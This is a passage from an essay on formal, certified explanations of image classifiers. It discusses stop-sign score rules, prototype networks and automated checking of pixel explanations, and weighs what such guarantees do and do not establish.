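If the word score is 1, the answer is "Stop" whatever the other two scores are. Anyone can read this explanation, and the proof takes one line. But the guarantee starts from the scores instead of the pixels, so it doesn't cover a sticker that lowers the word score. A verifier could add a proof that the score stays high under small changes to the image, but that would require analysing the large image network after all. Even then, the proof would not establish that the score responds to the word rather than to something that usually accompanied it in the training pictures.

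Prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, have a similar weakness. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) points out that two pictures can have the same list of most similar prototypes and still receive different answers, as happened to the bank's customers Clive and Bessie. The paper proposes extending the list until it guarantees the answer. This repairs the logic of the explanation, but a person still has to trust the network's measure of similarity between patches.

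### Explanations that nobody reads

Defenders of formal explanations can fairly reply that a result can be useful even if it isn't readable, like the proof that a processor multiplies correctly, which nobody reads in full. Marques-Silva argues that explanations without rigour create distrust in high-risk uses, and that rigour includes certifying the computed explanations. An explanation of 700 pixels with a certificate meets that standard. An investigator can store it, and another laboratory can check it years later without trusting the manufacturer or its verifier.

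Programs can also search large explanations for possible problems. If a dataset records where each road sign is, a program can check thousands of explanations and list those with necessary pixels outside the sign. It should count only the decisive pixels. Engineers then have a short list of suspicious decisions, each with an altered picture they can inspect and test on the car's computer.
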